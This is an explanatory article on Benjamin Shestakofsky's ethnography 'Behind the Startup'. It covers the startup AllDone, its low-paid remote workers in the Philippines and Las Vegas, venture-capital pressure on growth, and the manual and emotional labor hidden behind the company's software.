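# Benjamin Shestakofsky's "Behind the Startup" and the hidden workforce of AllDone

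## The book, the company and the nineteen months of fieldwork

*Behind the Startup* (2024), by the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky, is about everyday work inside a young technology company in San Francisco. Shestakofsky worked there from February 2012 to August 2013 and kept notes throughout. Sociologists call this method participant observation, because the researcher takes part in the life of the group under study. Shestakofsky gave the company the pseudonym AllDone and changed the names of its staff. AllDone ran a website where people who needed a plumber, a maths tutor or a wedding photographer could get quotes from several at once.

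*Behind the Startup*'s main claim is about money more than technology. According to the summary from its publisher, University of California Press, investors push a startup to grow as fast as possible because growth raises the value of their shares. This creates problems inside the company, which managers solve by combining software with low-paid human work. At AllDone, about 200 people in the Philippines and ten around Las Vegas, most of them women, did that work. The site's users had little reason to know about them.

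### From the buyer's form to the seller's quote

A few recent college graduates started AllDone in a San Francisco townhouse in 2009, wanting to build an "Amazon for local services". They opened the site nationwide early the next year. Most of the detail here about how the company worked comes from Shestakofsky (2018), *Working Algorithms*, the Berkeley dissertation that the book grew out of.

A buyer with an overgrown lawn types the service she wants into a box (the site covered more than 600 kinds), then fills in a short form. She selects the jobs she needs, from mowing to aeration, and gives the lawn's rough size, how often she wants the work done and when. She can also add anything else the sellers should know. After she submits the form, she sees a message saying to expect quotes by e-mail within 24 hours.

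AllDone then sends her request to nearby sellers who might be able to do the job. People in the Philippines did much of this matching by hand, as Shestakofsky explained in Penn Today's *‘Behind the Startup’ looks at venture capital and inequality*. Each chosen seller gets an e-mail or a text message. A seller who wants the job pays AllDone to send a quote, which includes a price estimate, a note of what the price covers and a pitch. After that, the buyer and seller deal with each other directly, and AllDone takes no formal responsibility for the outcome.

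According to the dissertation, AllDone charged sellers for contacting buyers, so sellers paid before anyone had hired them, and the two parties settled payment for the job themselves. In an interview with University of California Press, Shestakofsky says more loosely that AllDone took a cut of transactions. During his time there, the charge changed from a flat monthly fee to a price for each contact. More quotes gave buyers more choice and AllDone more income, so the request form mattered. When Shestakofsky arrived, 60 percent of the service categories had no questions of their own, and his first assignment was to add them. The company's data indicated that buyers who saw questions were more likely to finish their requests. Adding the missing questions would probably double the number of visits that ended in a request, and might bring in another $10,000 a month. Three managers had begun the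 job months earlier and given up less than halfway through. Shestakofsky guesses that they found it tedious.

By June 2013 more than 250,000 sellers had signed up, though only 25,000 sent a quote that month. The company was forwarding more than 100,000 requests a month, five times as many as a year before.

### Three work sites

The people behind these numbers worked in three places, and they had strikingly little in common.

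| | San Francisco | Philippines | Las Vegas area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | about 20 | about 200 | about 10 |
| Sex | all but two men | over two-thirds women | almost all women |
| Age | almost all in their 20s | mostly 20 to 40 | mostly middle-aged |
| Education | selective or elite colleges | mostly college-educated | mostly no college degree |
| Task | software, design, marketing, operations | routine data processing | telephone contact with users |
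| Status | employees | contractors | contractors |

AllDone's contractors worked for the company without the status or benefits of employees, but most members of its two remote teams worked full time from home with no end date. Managers recruited the Philippine team through oDesk, a freelancing platform that later became Upwork, and the Las Vegas team through Craigslist ads. Shestakofsky told Larry Au (2024), in *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*, that remote contractors made up 92 percent of the workforce.

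The San Francisco office was a converted loft where a cook trained at the Cordon Bleu made lunch and left dinner in the refrigerator. Staff had yoga classes and monthly chair massages. Their job was to keep changing things, which Shestakofsky calls the labor of innovation. In his first performance review, he was warned against spending long hours on "grinder projects". He was supposed to design a process, hand it to a contractor or one of the remote teams, and move on.

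### Why the numbers had to rise

Venture capital is money that funds invest in young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. A fund raises most of this money from outside investors, adds some of its own and spreads it across a portfolio of startups. Shestakofsky told Au that a fund expects about nine in ten of them to fail. Failures include startups that close and those that survive, perhaps even at a modest profit, but never become valuable enough to matter to the fund.

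A modest success can't make up for a fund's many failures. Suppose a fund puts a million dollars into each of ten companies and nine return nothing. The tenth has to return ten million dollars just for the investors to get their money back. Tripling in value would please most owners, but it would leave this fund seven million dollars short. Nobody knows in advance which company will succeed, so all ten have to aim for that tenfold return.

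Shestakofsky's example of a tenth company is Airbnb, the home-rental site. He says that the venture firm Sequoia Capital first invested $585,000, which became more than $4 billion after Airbnb went public, a 7,000-fold gain. Sequoia Capital's *Airbnb IPO* also puts its April 2009 investment at $585,000. The end value depends on the date used to price the shares. Business Insider reported that the $585,000 bought about 58 million of them. At the offer price of $68, which KANDO's *airbnb inc* lists, they were worth a little under $4 billion, or some 6,700 times the investment, so he seems to have used roughly that price. By the close of the first day's trading, at about $145 a share, they were worth around $8.4 billion.

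Still, the seed money is an unusually flattering example, because Sequoia kept buying Airbnb shares. Business Insider puts its total spending at about $280 million, while Weinberg's *Airbnb's Biggest IPO Winners* puts it at $260 million. Using the larger figure, the whole position had gained about 43-fold at that first close, far less than the 7,000-fold gain on the seed money but enough to cover many failed investments.

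A fund makes this money when somebody else pays more for a startup's shares than it did, not from the startup's profits. The buyer may be a corporation that acquires the company, the public on a stock exchange or, before either of those, the investors in the next funding round. A round is one stage of venture investment. The first large one is usually called Series A and the next Series B. In the dissertation, Shestakofsky describes a cycle in which a company seeks money, secures it, spends it on whatever will produce impressive results, and uses those results to seek more. The numbers that matter to the company are therefore those the next investor will look at.

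AllDone's engineers followed those numbers on an internal dashboard called Vision, which tracked every action users took on the site. They tried to improve the numbers with A/B tests, in which one group of users sees a changed version of something, another group sees the original, and the developers compare what the two groups do. Most tests involved small changes, such as a bigger "submit" button that might get more buyers to finish the form. A gain of a fraction of a percent was worth having because its effect grew with the number of users.

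In one test, AllDone compared subject lines for the e-mails that told sellers about a new request. "New message from", followed by the buyer's name, brought the most opened messages and quotes. Josh, the product manager, worried that sellers might find it confusing or unfriendly, and that it might increase activity now but erode their trust later. Adam, the head engineer, disagreed: "we have to trick them into clicking for their own good." AllDone adopted the winning line, although the test had not measured the effects that worried Josh.

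Companies without venture investors run A/B tests too, of course, and a study of one firm cannot cleanly separate the effect of venture capital from that of ordinary competition. Shestakofsky's better evidence is the timing of what executives cared about. He divides his stay into three phases of about six months each:

- From February to July 2012, with the first round of venture money in hand, executives wanted more users and more requests. The software could not do everything this required, and the Philippine team filled the gap.
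- From August 2012 to February 2013 they wanted steady revenue, partly to attract a second round. Many users disliked the changes that followed, and the Las Vegas team had to deal with them.
- From March 2013 the company had its second round, and the new investors expected a more orderly organization. AllDone hired managers to provide one.

Shestakofsky uses "lags" for the gaps that opened in these phases when the managers' plans ran ahead of the machines, the users or the organization. He drew the boundaries between phases after he had left, when he reread his notes, so the phases are probably tidier than the months felt at the time. But the shifts in priority follow the funding, as his argument requires.

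### From unpaid intern to middle manager

After college, Shestakofsky joined a friend's startup, an online college guide in New York. The *New York Times Magazine* featured the guide, and the site crashed as soon as the article appeared. He kept thinking about the gap between how startups look and how they run, and in his second year of graduate school at Berkeley he went looking for a company to study. A friend, unnamed in the dissertation, introduced him to Martin, one of AllDone's founders and the friend's former high school classmate.

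On Shestakofsky's first visit, the office was "dead quiet" apart from typing and footsteps, and it seemed to him that software was taking over. Martin told him he was seeing only half of the operation and described the remote teams. Shestakofsky offered to work unpaid one day a week in exchange for research access. After five working days, Martin put him on the payroll and asked him to double his hours. A few months later, Shestakofsky withdrew from graduate school for a year to work full time as director of customer support and operations manager, reporting to the company's president.

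Shestakofsky's job at AllDone was very well suited to research. He ran the support teams in the Philippines and Las Vegas and relayed instructions between them and San Francisco. He visited the Philippines three times and Las Vegas nine times, sat in on the executives' weekly meetings, and read thousands of documents and emails. He jotted notes at his work computer as things happened, then began turning them into full fieldnotes on the subway home.

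Shestakofsky thinks AllDone let him in so readily partly because he took on dull jobs that the founders wanted to be rid of, and partly because they were proud of the remote teams and saw little to hide. He also fit in, as a white man and a graduate of a selective college who, at 28, was the average age in the office. Executives soon began presenting him as the employee who had dropped out of a Berkeley PhD to join AllDone, although he had told them he meant to go back.

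His interpretation of the material changed over the years. He had arrived to study office culture in San Francisco, but the remote teams turned his attention to the human labor behind software. *Working Algorithms* (Shestakofsky, 2017), an article in *Work and Occupations*, and his later dissertation of the same title examine that labor. In both, he addresses the dispute over whether automation will make workers obsolete and argues for complementarity, a relation in which a machine increases the need for human work instead of removing it. He found two kinds of this work at AllDone. In computational labor, people process information to support software or stand in for it. Emotional labor, a term he takes from the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, means managing the feelings one shows to produce feelings in a customer, and at AllDone it helped users put up with the software.

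The dissertation already had a chapter on venture capital, but the book moves investors to the center. Shestakofsky told Penn Today that he had wanted to step back further and ask what set the arrangement in motion. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) shows that this shift had begun by 2020, with an essay on "centering capital" in discussions of technology and work. He has since continued to write about the same nineteen months. *Cleaning up data work* (2024) is about how managers and Filipino contractors justified their unequal relationship to one another. In 2026, *Behind the Startup* won the Max Weber Book Award from the American Sociological Association's section on organizations, occupations and work. Shestakofsky, who wrote the book at the University of Pennsylvania, is now at Cornell, according to the profile *Benjamin Shestakofsky*.

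### The limits of a boss's view

Shestakofsky's job at AllDone gave him good access, but he observed the contractors as their manager, and he says he could seldom hear what they told each other when no manager was listening. Some former colleagues spoke more freely after he had left. For the most part, though, his account of life on the remote teams describes what people were willing to show a superior, including any praise for the job. His evidence about decisions in San Francisco is much stronger than his evidence about how contractors felt.

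Shestakofsky passed up some chances to learn more. Tanya, a phone agent in Las Vegas, once invited him into her team's online chat. He stayed out after Carol, the team's leader, warned him that its members only wanted to go around her with their complaints. Months later, when Tanya's job was in danger, she asked to speak to him in confidence. He showed Carol the message and did not take up the request. His rule was to do nothing for his research that an ordinary manager in his place would not have done, and he feared undermining Carol's authority. Carol fired Tanya, who could not claim unemployment benefits because she was a contractor. He wrote in his notes that he felt partly responsible.

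Shestakofsky also had a financial stake in the company because, like other full-time staff in San Francisco, he received stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Someone told him that his grant would be worth $1 million if he stayed four years and the company reached a value of $1 billion. The company eventually passed that value, but he had left long before the four years were up, and he later learned that each new funding round had diluted the existing options. He told Au that he sometimes caught himself daydreaming about the money alongside his colleagues. He considers this a source of insight as well as bias, because he felt for himself how strong the pull was.

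Shestakofsky's work as a manager also changed what he was studying. He tried to limit this by continuing his predecessors' policies and asking subordinates for their opinions before giving his own. Still, he sometimes stepped in when he disliked what he saw. He got the remote teams advance notice of changes to the site, so that they no longer learned of them from angry customers. He also asked for higher pay for the Las Vegas team but did not get it. He writes that by keeping his position he was "in some ways complicit" in the suffering of the people under him. He wanted to use a close study of one company to revise general ideas about work and technology, and did not claim that AllDone was typical of startups.

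Shestakofsky has written a separate article on these dilemmas, "Managing in the Field: Doing Ethnography as a Boss", and presented it to the American Sociological Association in August 2023. In September 2024 his list of publications described it as under revision for *Qualitative Sociology*. It does not appear to have come out since.

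## How workers in the Philippines did the software's work by hand

When a buyer submitted a request on AllDone, a worker on the matching team in the Philippines opened it in a web portal and checked whether it was real. In a post for the anthropology blog CASTAC, revised in January 2016, Shestakofsky gives the example of a fake request the worker would delete, in which Mickey Mouse of Orlando wants a dog trainer for Pluto. For a genuine request, the portal listed local sellers in related trades, and the worker selected everyone who seemed suitable. The software then notified those sellers. AllDone's users had no way of knowing that a person had made the match.

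The team worked around the clock and grew from 30 to 68 people in the first half of 2012. According to Shestakofsky's dissertation, buyers' requests rose by almost 50 percent in the first quarter of that year and by another 75 percent in the second. Requests therefore reached about 2.6 times their late-2011 level, while the team became 2.3 times as large. A matching program could have handled most of that growth at little extra cost, but matching by hand required adding people almost in proportion to the requests.

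### Programs written in plain English

Shestakofsky calls the matching team's work "computational labor". An algorithm is a set of rules for turning one piece of information into another, and he pointed out to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that people have carried out algorithms by hand for hundreds of years. AllDone's San Francisco office called writing the team's rules "process engineering", and Shestakofsky, as operations manager, did more of it than anyone.

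He wrote the instructions in ordinary English, sometimes with photos, videos or a decision tree, and tried to cover every case a worker might meet. Managers in the Philippines then "debugged" his draft by going through each task, asking about anything unclear and waiting for him to fix it before they passed the instructions on. Once the work was under way, they also answered their teams' questions, so few reached San Francisco. The process was meant to get everyone to read a task the same way, which made workers nearly interchangeable. Executives called the result AllDone's "human machine".

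No set of instructions covers everything. Much of the work depended on skills the workers already had and nobody had to explain, which was one of three reasons AllDone used people.

### What software couldn't do

AllDone found most of its buyers through search engines, which rank a page higher when respected websites link to it. In early 2012 the company surveyed its sellers about business conditions where they worked, published the results and tried to get news sites to link to them. It paid a public relations firm $30,000 to help. At the same time, two managers in San Francisco asked Christine, a team leader in the Philippines, to recruit about two dozen people to look up everyone in the United States who might write about local business.

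The workers needed each person's name, e-mail address, Twitter handle and employer. A person looking at a newspaper's website can usually tell which name belongs to the business reporter. But every site arranges this information differently, so in 2012 it would have been extremely hard to write a program that found it reliably. Shestakofsky calls this human ability tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't spell out as rules. The team collected 50,000 contacts, including bloggers, politicians and think tanks. An automated system sent each of them a "personalized" pitch, and the workers logged the replies and followed up with people who hadn't answered. The project brought in hundreds of links and, by Shestakofsky's count, 50 times as many stories as the public relations firm had.

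Shestakofsky puts the cost at one-third of the firm's fee, which would be $10,000. That doesn't seem to fit his other figures. The team logged more than 11,000 hours, and at about $2 an hour the wages alone come to $22,000, nearly three-quarters of the firm's fee. The hours look right, at about 30 a week per person over three and a half months, which is close to the average for the whole Philippine workforce. The mistake is probably in the ratio, and he may have meant that the team cost a third less than the firm.

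Even at $22,000, each story cost less than a sixtieth as much as one of the firm's. This is partly because the firm placed so few stories, at most about 20 if "hundreds" of links means fewer than a thousand.

When the project ended, AllDone dismissed some of the team and moved others to different work. Then colleagues in San Francisco began asking for projects of their own, and the company had Christine rebuild the group as a permanent team for odd jobs.

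### What engineers chose not to automate

In other cases the engineers could have written the software but decided against it. AllDone had only four engineers at the start of 2012, and recruiting more took up at least half their working time that quarter. Shestakofsky calls their solution "reverse substitution" because people took over a task from a computer.

In Shestakofsky's clearest example, AllDone's product team wondered whether buyers would be more likely to contact a seller if they could see a link to the seller's profile on the review site Yelp. Yelp offered tools for importing this information automatically, but Bill, the engineer in charge, didn't want to spend time learning them for a feature that might fail, so he had workers in the Philippines look up 9,000 sellers by hand. He put some of what they found on AllDone's pages, saw no statistically significant effect on buyers and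 dropped the idea.

Shestakofsky puts the matching team in this category too, because software could have made the matches, perhaps less well, but the engineers had other priorities. The boundary with the first category is unclear here, since choosing suitable sellers from a list takes some judgment.

Because wages in the Philippines were low, a task could stay with workers there long after the technical obstacle to automating it had gone, or when there had never been one. Over dinner one evening, Carter, a co-founder and AllDone's president, described what the company would do without cheap labor in the Philippines. He said it would automate the matching and stop proofreading sellers' profiles. When he got to background checks, Adam, the head engineer, interrupted to say that they could already automate those with a short script, but it was "just not worth it because Team Philippines is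 so cheap."

### Getting past the search engines

The third reason was that people could get around another company's software. Search engines favor pages containing the words people type, such as "affordable tutor", but penalize pages whose text appears to come from a program written to exploit this. AllDone's engineers wanted to generate such text automatically but thought the risk was too high.

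AllDone had a writing team in the Philippines. A portal showed each writer a description of a seller and the most popular search terms for that service, and the writer produced a short text that used them. The team wrote about 50,000 of these a month, and the engineers added them to thousands of automatically generated pages. Shestakofsky calls this a workaround. The texts served the same purpose as machine-written ones but lacked the marks of machine writing that search engines' systems were built to detect.

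In the second quarter of 2012, managers expanded the team from 37 writers to 53 and began paying them by the piece instead of by the hour. Output almost doubled while the number of writers rose by only 43 percent, so each writer must have been producing about a third more than before, on average. At 50,000 texts a month, each of the 53 writers would have completed one every eight or nine minutes if they worked the Philippine team's average hours.

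### Who knew about the work

AllDone passed off people's work as software, so its website seemed automated to users. Users did have contact with the Philippine team by e-mail, where 20 people answered well over 10,000 messages a week, mostly by choosing from dozens of prewritten replies and editing them as needed. These replies read like a machine's, and some customers noticed that they were semi-automated.

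AllDone also hid this work from investors. Nathan Schneider, who reviewed the book for the journal *Information & Culture*, reports that when investors joined the site to test it, remote workers gave them more personal service and disguised it as the software's normal operation. This seems more serious than hiding the work from buyers. A homeowner who wants a plumber may not care who picked the names, but an investor has good reason to ask how much of the product is software.

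The team's existence was no secret. Veronica, its general manager, gave an interview to an American reporter who was writing about AllDone. Everyone in the San Francisco office knew about the team, but most had only a vague idea of what its members did. The engineers rarely returned to a process once it was running. Filipino managers sent them lists of bugs and suggested improvements to the portals but mostly got no answer, and Shestakofsky's notes record just one occasion when an engineer asked a team leader how a portal could work better. Some did feel uneasy. Brett, an engineer who had sent a tedious job to the Philippines, told Shestakofsky, "I felt bad making them do it."

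### Two dollars an hour

AllDone found its workforce in the Philippines by accident. Soon after the launch, the founders got tired of correcting the spelling in sellers' profiles, many of which were badly written. They advertised for a proofreader on oDesk and gave the applicants a sample task. Veronica, then in her mid-20s and living near Manila, was the fastest and had the best English. She also asked for 90 percent less than the American applicants. Carter called it a "mind-blowing, jaw-dropping moment".

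By 2012 the ordinary members of the Philippine team earned about $2 an hour. Including managers, the team averaged $2.50 an hour and 31 hours a week, so AllDone paid all 200 people a total of roughly $15,500 a week, or a little over $800,000 a year. The workers supplied their own computers and internet connections. AllDone gave them no health coverage and paid nothing into their social security accounts. Because it was not legally established in the Philippines, it also didn't provide the proof of employment that would have helped them borrow money. Some complained of boredom and isolation, or of getting fewer hours than they had counted on. Others asked for raises or a share in the company.

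Most still seem to have thought it a good job compared with what else they could get. Over half a million Filipino college graduates were out of work in 2012. Call centers were among the better-paid options, and an executive who oversaw 500 agents at one told Shestakofsky that they typically worked from 11 at night to 7 in the morning, with a commute of up to two hours. They took abuse from customers while managers listened in, and the company graded them on a curve. At AllDone, only about a tenth of the team dealt with customers, and nobody had to commute.

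Malinda had trained as a nurse but couldn't find a nursing job, and spent three years in a call center booking appointments for American doctors. At AllDone she started at 3 a.m., stopped to give her two children breakfast, and fitted in more work around lunch and a nap. John had worked in the Middle East for ten years and later worked illegally as a janitor in London. He called the AllDone job "a blessing" because it let him live at home.

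In a typical month, only a handful of the 200 workers quit or were dismissed. Five departures a month would still be 30 percent a year, so turnover was low mainly compared with call centers. Many of those dismissed were recent recruits who hadn't worked the expected hours.

Shestakofsky told Au that the work at AllDone was monotonous but not necessarily stressful, and that the company wasn't the "digital sweatshop" people might imagine. Managers cared about growth above all, he said, and had little reason to push people earning $2 an hour to do more. The dissertation has some good evidence for this. oDesk could take screenshots and webcam pictures of people at work, yet supervision was fairly relaxed and few workers had to meet fixed targets. When a deputy manager in the Philippines offered to limit paid time for reading e-mail to an hour a week, Carter told her there was "no need for us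 to be stingy".

The writing team doesn't fit Shestakofsky's explanation of the relaxed pace well, because its managers introduced piece rates to raise productivity and the writers did speed up. His explanation also implies that workers could hardly rely on the relaxed pace, since it depended on wages staying very low and investors continuing to care more about growth than costs.

Bonnie Nardi, an informatics scholar, made a broader objection in a comment under the CASTAC post. She worried about what she saw as easy acceptance of low-paid jobs in a race to the bottom, particularly for workers in the United States. Shestakofsky replied that he shared her concern about American wages and security. At AllDone, though, the Filipino workers were mostly competing with software rather than with Americans. Carter reckoned that without the Filipino workers, nearly all these jobs would have been automated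 or disappeared, and two people in San Francisco would have answered e-mails for the minimum wage. This doesn't show that $2 an hour was fair.

### "AllDone Love"

New employees in San Francisco received an e-mail describing AllDone as "a professional sports team, not a family". The company's recruitment page for the Philippines described it as "a community and a family" and included a video, set to Coldplay and U2, of workers talking about how much they loved their jobs.

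The style started with the workers. Early on, a new hire filled her e-mails with emoticons and exclamation points. Veronica was mortified because she expected Carter to find them unprofessional, but he loved them. He later helped the Filipino managers write down the team's "family values", using the online shoe store Zappos as a model, and people began calling the whole thing "AllDone Love".

Executives flew to the Philippines to maintain their relationship with the workers. On Shestakofsky's first trip, he, Carter and Martin traveled from city to city holding parties for the local workers. They avoided talking about work, asked people about their families and hobbies, and gave speeches saying "I love you all" in Tagalog. Their hosts met them at airports with banners showing the visitors' faces and sent them home with handmade scrapbooks. One worker wrote afterwards to thank the founders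 for what they had done for "many lowly people like me".

The Americans played down the difference in rank, while the Filipinos emphasized it. Shestakofsky was uncomfortable with this at the time, but came to see some sense in it. He draws on research on clientelism, a relationship in which a powerful person gives protection and benefits to someone of lower status in return for loyalty and service. Clientelism in the Philippines goes back through American and Spanish rule. Thanking the boss for his generosity also reminds him of his obligations, and the workers' thanks seem to have had some effect. The managers who knew the team best told Shestakofsky that planning possible layoffs during an earlier cash shortage had been among their most painful experiences at the company. When automation later threatened the matching team, executives spent months looking for other work for its members.

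The arrangement gave AllDone a stable workforce and relieved its managers' guilt. After his first visit, Carter wrote to the San Francisco staff about workers who had spent several days' earnings on a seven-hour bus ride to a party. He was there to thank them "for writing thousands of blurbs for $2.50/hr", but they had thanked him instead. He concluded that nothing would satisfy him more than employing thousands of people like them. A marketing manager told Shestakofsky that even at twice the pay, the team wouldn't be as happy if AllDone didn't treat them well. Doubling their pay would have cost about another $800,000 a year, much more than treating them well.

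Shestakofsky returned to this relationship in his later article *Cleaning Up Data Work*. As he summarized it for Au, San Francisco staff eased their shame about the gap in pay and authority by treating the relationship as one of fun and friendship, and the Filipino workers helped by portraying them as heroic job creators. He argues that these practices kept the arrangement stable, which benefited both the workers and the firm in the short term, but also reproduced the global inequalities they made easier to live with. The dissertation gives more weight to what the two sides had in common.

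How the workers actually felt is much harder to say. In an anonymous company survey, they gave AllDone an average of 9.5 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend working there to a friend. But management ran the survey, and the thanks workers gave at parties and in e-mails were also addressed to management. Shestakofsky was also their boss, spent just 31 days in the Philippines and couldn't follow conversations in Tagalog. He thinks the displays of affection matched real feelings to varying degrees and doesn't try to settle the matter. He felt some of that affection himself, and was reminded of summer camp on a van ride back to Manila with a colleague asleep on his shoulder.

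The workers' behavior is better evidence than their statements. They tended to stay and brought in friends and relatives, which suggests that the job compared well with the alternatives but doesn't show whether they loved the company. In survey responses, some even complained about colleagues who "forget to show how thankful they are", so gratitude was at least partly something workers expected of each other. But according to Schneider, many of the Filipino workers eventually believed that AllDone had betrayed its obligations to the family, because they had not shared in the company's success.

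## How the Las Vegas phone team moved sellers to higher prices

In mid-2012, AllDone began looking for a way to charge its busiest sellers much more. In 2011 it had started offering a subscription that let sellers send unlimited quotes for a flat monthly fee. Sellers then sent far more quotes, and Shestakofsky credits the increase with helping AllDone win its first large funding round. But revenue fell behind use, because a subscriber who answered ten requests a month in 2011 and twenty in 2012 paid the same in both years.

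Peter, the chief executive, told the staff to more than double monthly revenue within six months, partly to attract the next investors. In a Series A round "you're selling a dream", he said, but in a Series B "you're selling a spreadsheet". Shestakofsky puts the equivalent growth rate at 4.1 percent a week, which would nearly triple revenue in six months.

AllDone first tested two other ways of charging. In one, sellers paid a commission only when they got the job, but buyers didn't pay through the site, so AllDone had to rely on sellers to report when they were hired. In the other, buyers could purchase a fixed package on the spot, such as four hours of a DJ's time, but few wanted to. Executives then settled on coins, an internal currency that sellers would buy and spend on each quote. Some heavy users would pay five to ten times as much as before for the same thing.

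### Eleven e-mails and nearly 100 calls

The engineers first announced the change by automated e-mail. They sent 11 messages and got five negative replies. Adam, the head engineer, suggested phoning the most valuable subscribers instead. Carol, who led the Las Vegas team, and Nancy, who looked after the biggest accounts, made nearly 100 trial calls.

Most of the sellers were furious. They thought AllDone was greedy or preparing to go public, and the second guess was nearly right. Carol called the work "guerilla warfare" but reported that she and Nancy had persuaded most of the sellers to try coins, often after 15 or 20 minutes and "a lot of tap dancing". Shestakofsky worried about putting the whole team through this, so he forwarded her report to San Francisco and warned that the calls had been "brutal". Adam concluded that the calls were "a really good use of the phone team".

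This was weak evidence for a company that ran controlled tests even on the size of a button. AllDone counted complaints in the e-mail test and promises in the phone test, but neither count showed how many sellers would keep buying coins. Adam himself said that everyone on the phone was upset too.

The product team did learn from the calls what sellers objected to. For another three months the agents phoned a few dozen sellers every week or so and passed on their reactions, while the product team kept adjusting the offer. It cut the price of a coin, wrote a new refund policy and lowered the limit on quotes per request from ten to five. The lower limit was a concession to sellers, who would pay more for each quote but have better odds on popular requests. When ten sellers compete for one job, their average chance of getting it is at most one in ten, compared with at most one in five with five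 sellers.

### Five weeks on the phone

After four months of testing, AllDone introduced coins across the country over five weeks. The ten members of the Las Vegas team called nearly 5,000 subscribers, or about 20 each per day in a five-day week. At 15 to 20 minutes a call, each member would have spent between five hours and six hours 40 minutes a day arguing with sellers, not counting the many sellers who called the team. Some subscribers presumably didn't answer or took the news calmly, so the total may have been lower. Still, the estimate fits Shestakofsky's description of insults and abuse "for eight hours a day", which brought every member of the team to tears. He kept that sentence in his 2024 book, as quoted in Penn Today.

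If all ten worked 40 hours a week at $10 an hour, their wages for the five weeks came to $20,000, or about $4 for each subscriber on the list.

Revenue climbed, and executives later saw the end of subscriptions as the most pivotal moment in the company's history. The change also gave them a simple story to tell investors, with a line graph that turned upward when AllDone introduced coins. More than 40 investors had rejected AllDone before its first round, but this time a leading venture firm, which Shestakofsky calls Goalpost, invested $12.5 million.

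After the prices changed, half of the sellers who had been sending five or more quotes a month stopped sending any. Some would have left anyway, but a loss of that size suggests that many rejected the new prices. Those who stayed also disliked paying just to ask a buyer for a missing detail, and AllDone eventually offered a free question service, which people in the Philippines screened.

The price rise was so steep that AllDone could lose that many sellers without losing revenue. If the price of a quote goes up fivefold and half the sellers leave while the rest carry on as before, the group brings in two and a half times as much money. The remaining sellers could even send fewer than half as many quotes as before, and AllDone would still come out ahead.

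These departures also make it harder to judge the phone team's work, because a seller who agreed to try coins might leave a month later. Carter, the company's president, wrote that AllDone "absolutely could not have made this critical transition without Vegas". He may well be right, but AllDone had no comparable group of subscribers who got only an e-mail during the rollout, so nobody can say how many sellers stayed because of the calls.

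### The investors' own requests

The Las Vegas team also secretly gave special service to investors who tested the site. Ordinary buyers had to wait for whatever quotes came in, but AllDone's engineers had set up the software to flag e-mail domains that might belong to venture firms. Any request from one of these addresses went to Las Vegas as a "VIP request", and agents phoned suitable sellers to urge them to quote promptly.

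It's unclear how much this helped, since the revenue graph was probably more persuasive than a test request. But anyone who judged the site by using it got a service that AllDone couldn't have offered to everybody. Peter reported that the investors had been impressed by AllDone's "efficiency" because it had signed up so many sellers without a sales force, though it had used something very much like a sales force to keep those sellers at the new prices.

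### Building, repairing and preserving trust

Shestakofsky describes the calls as emotional labor. The agents wanted to gain sellers' trust, and sometimes they had to build it from nothing because the sign-up pages contained as little explanation as possible to get sellers through quickly.

Shestakofsky listened in Carol's home office as she took a call from a man named Ted, who asked for Theresa. Carol worked out that Theresa was a buyer whose request AllDone had sent him. Ted didn't understand what a request was, and Shestakofsky began to suspect that he didn't know what AllDone was either. Carol asked whether he was near a computer, and when he hesitated, she offered to go through his requests over the phone. Theresa needed upholstery, but Ted only refinished furniture. After Carol explained the system, he asked whether it was going to cost him $1.99. She said he would have paid only if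 he had accepted the request. He decided to talk it over with his colleague Gary. The call lasted fifteen minutes and cost AllDone about $2.50 in wages, more than Ted's quote would have brought in.

Other sellers understood the site and felt cheated. They had paid for quotes and heard nothing back, and some accused AllDone of inventing buyers. Several pointed out that if five wedding photographers quoted on a bad request, AllDone made $75 and the photographers got nothing. Before the push for revenue, the Philippine e-mail team had refunded anyone who asked. The Las Vegas agents still gave some refunds, but they also tried to repair the relationship by listening, coaching and what they called "tough love". Nancy asked one angry contractor whether he usually won every job he priced. She went through other sellers' quotes with them and pointed out spelling mistakes. This advice was often useful,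 but it also shifted the blame to the seller. It didn't address the complaint about bad requests, and the sellers were right that AllDone earned as much from a bad request as from a good one unless it gave the money back.

The coin calls were meant to preserve trust that the company was about to damage. Shestakofsky told Au that a 30- to 45-minute conversation can do a lot to establish trust in a technological system. The agents can't have given most subscribers that long, since 20 such calls would take at least ten hours.

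In *Making Platforms Work*, Shestakofsky and Kelkar (2020) use "relationship labor" to mean the human work through which platforms try to win users' consent. They argue that many platforms leave this work out of their accounts of what they do. For the coin calls, "consent" seems a better word than "trust". Adam summed up the typical response as "I'm upset, but I'm going to try it", which a seller can say without trusting the company.

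### Ten dollars an hour

Carter chose the Las Vegas area because wages were low and many people there had worked in hospitality. "Las Vegas is the Philippines of America," he said over dinner. "Hot, crowded, and affordable." He also expected American workers to get on better with American callers, some of whom refused to speak to anyone with a Filipino accent.

The pay was five times what an ordinary worker in the Philippines earned, but each dollar bought less. An agent working full time all year at $10 an hour made $20,800 without benefits and, as a contractor, also paid the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. Wesleyan University's *In a New Book, Alumnus Examines Venture Capital’s Impact on Startups* (2024) puts the pay near the minimum wage, and Schneider, in his review of the book, puts it well below a living wage. Carter told Shestakofsky that some agents received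 food stamps. One lost her apartment while working for AllDone. Sharon worked in a converted closet and couldn't afford to run the air conditioning all day, so she sweated until her glasses slid down her nose. Carter liked the idea of hiring people in "semi-retirement" because they would be less ambitious, but Shestakofsky could think of perhaps one agent who fit that description.

The constant changes to the site hardly affected the Philippine team, which mostly did routine work away from customers. But Shestakofsky sent the Las Vegas agents long weekly e-mails about changes they would have to explain, often to people who were already shouting. The software also embarrassed them. A buyer who had made five requests might get five calls in a row from different agents. Sharon came to one training meeting with a handwritten list of faults, but the engineers rarely fixed anything that had little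 effect on revenue.

Training was weak too. The Philippine team had several layers of managers, instruction videos and detailed guides, while the Las Vegas team had only Carol. She hired people for their manner more than their computer skills, and she struggled with the software herself. She told agents little so they wouldn't worry, a policy she called "clueless and happy". As a result, some agents couldn't tell a buyer how long matching would take and didn't know what the team in the Philippines did.

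San Francisco managers came to associate Las Vegas with "drama". Shestakofsky's explanation is that the Las Vegas team had harder work, relatively worse pay and almost no chance of promotion. This is more convincing than Carter's view that national culture made Filipinos deferential and Americans individualistic. The contrast between the Las Vegas and Philippine teams was probably also smaller than it looked from San Francisco. Veronica, who ran the Philippine team, told Shestakofsky she tried to keep most personnel problems from the founders, whereas Carol was more open about hers.

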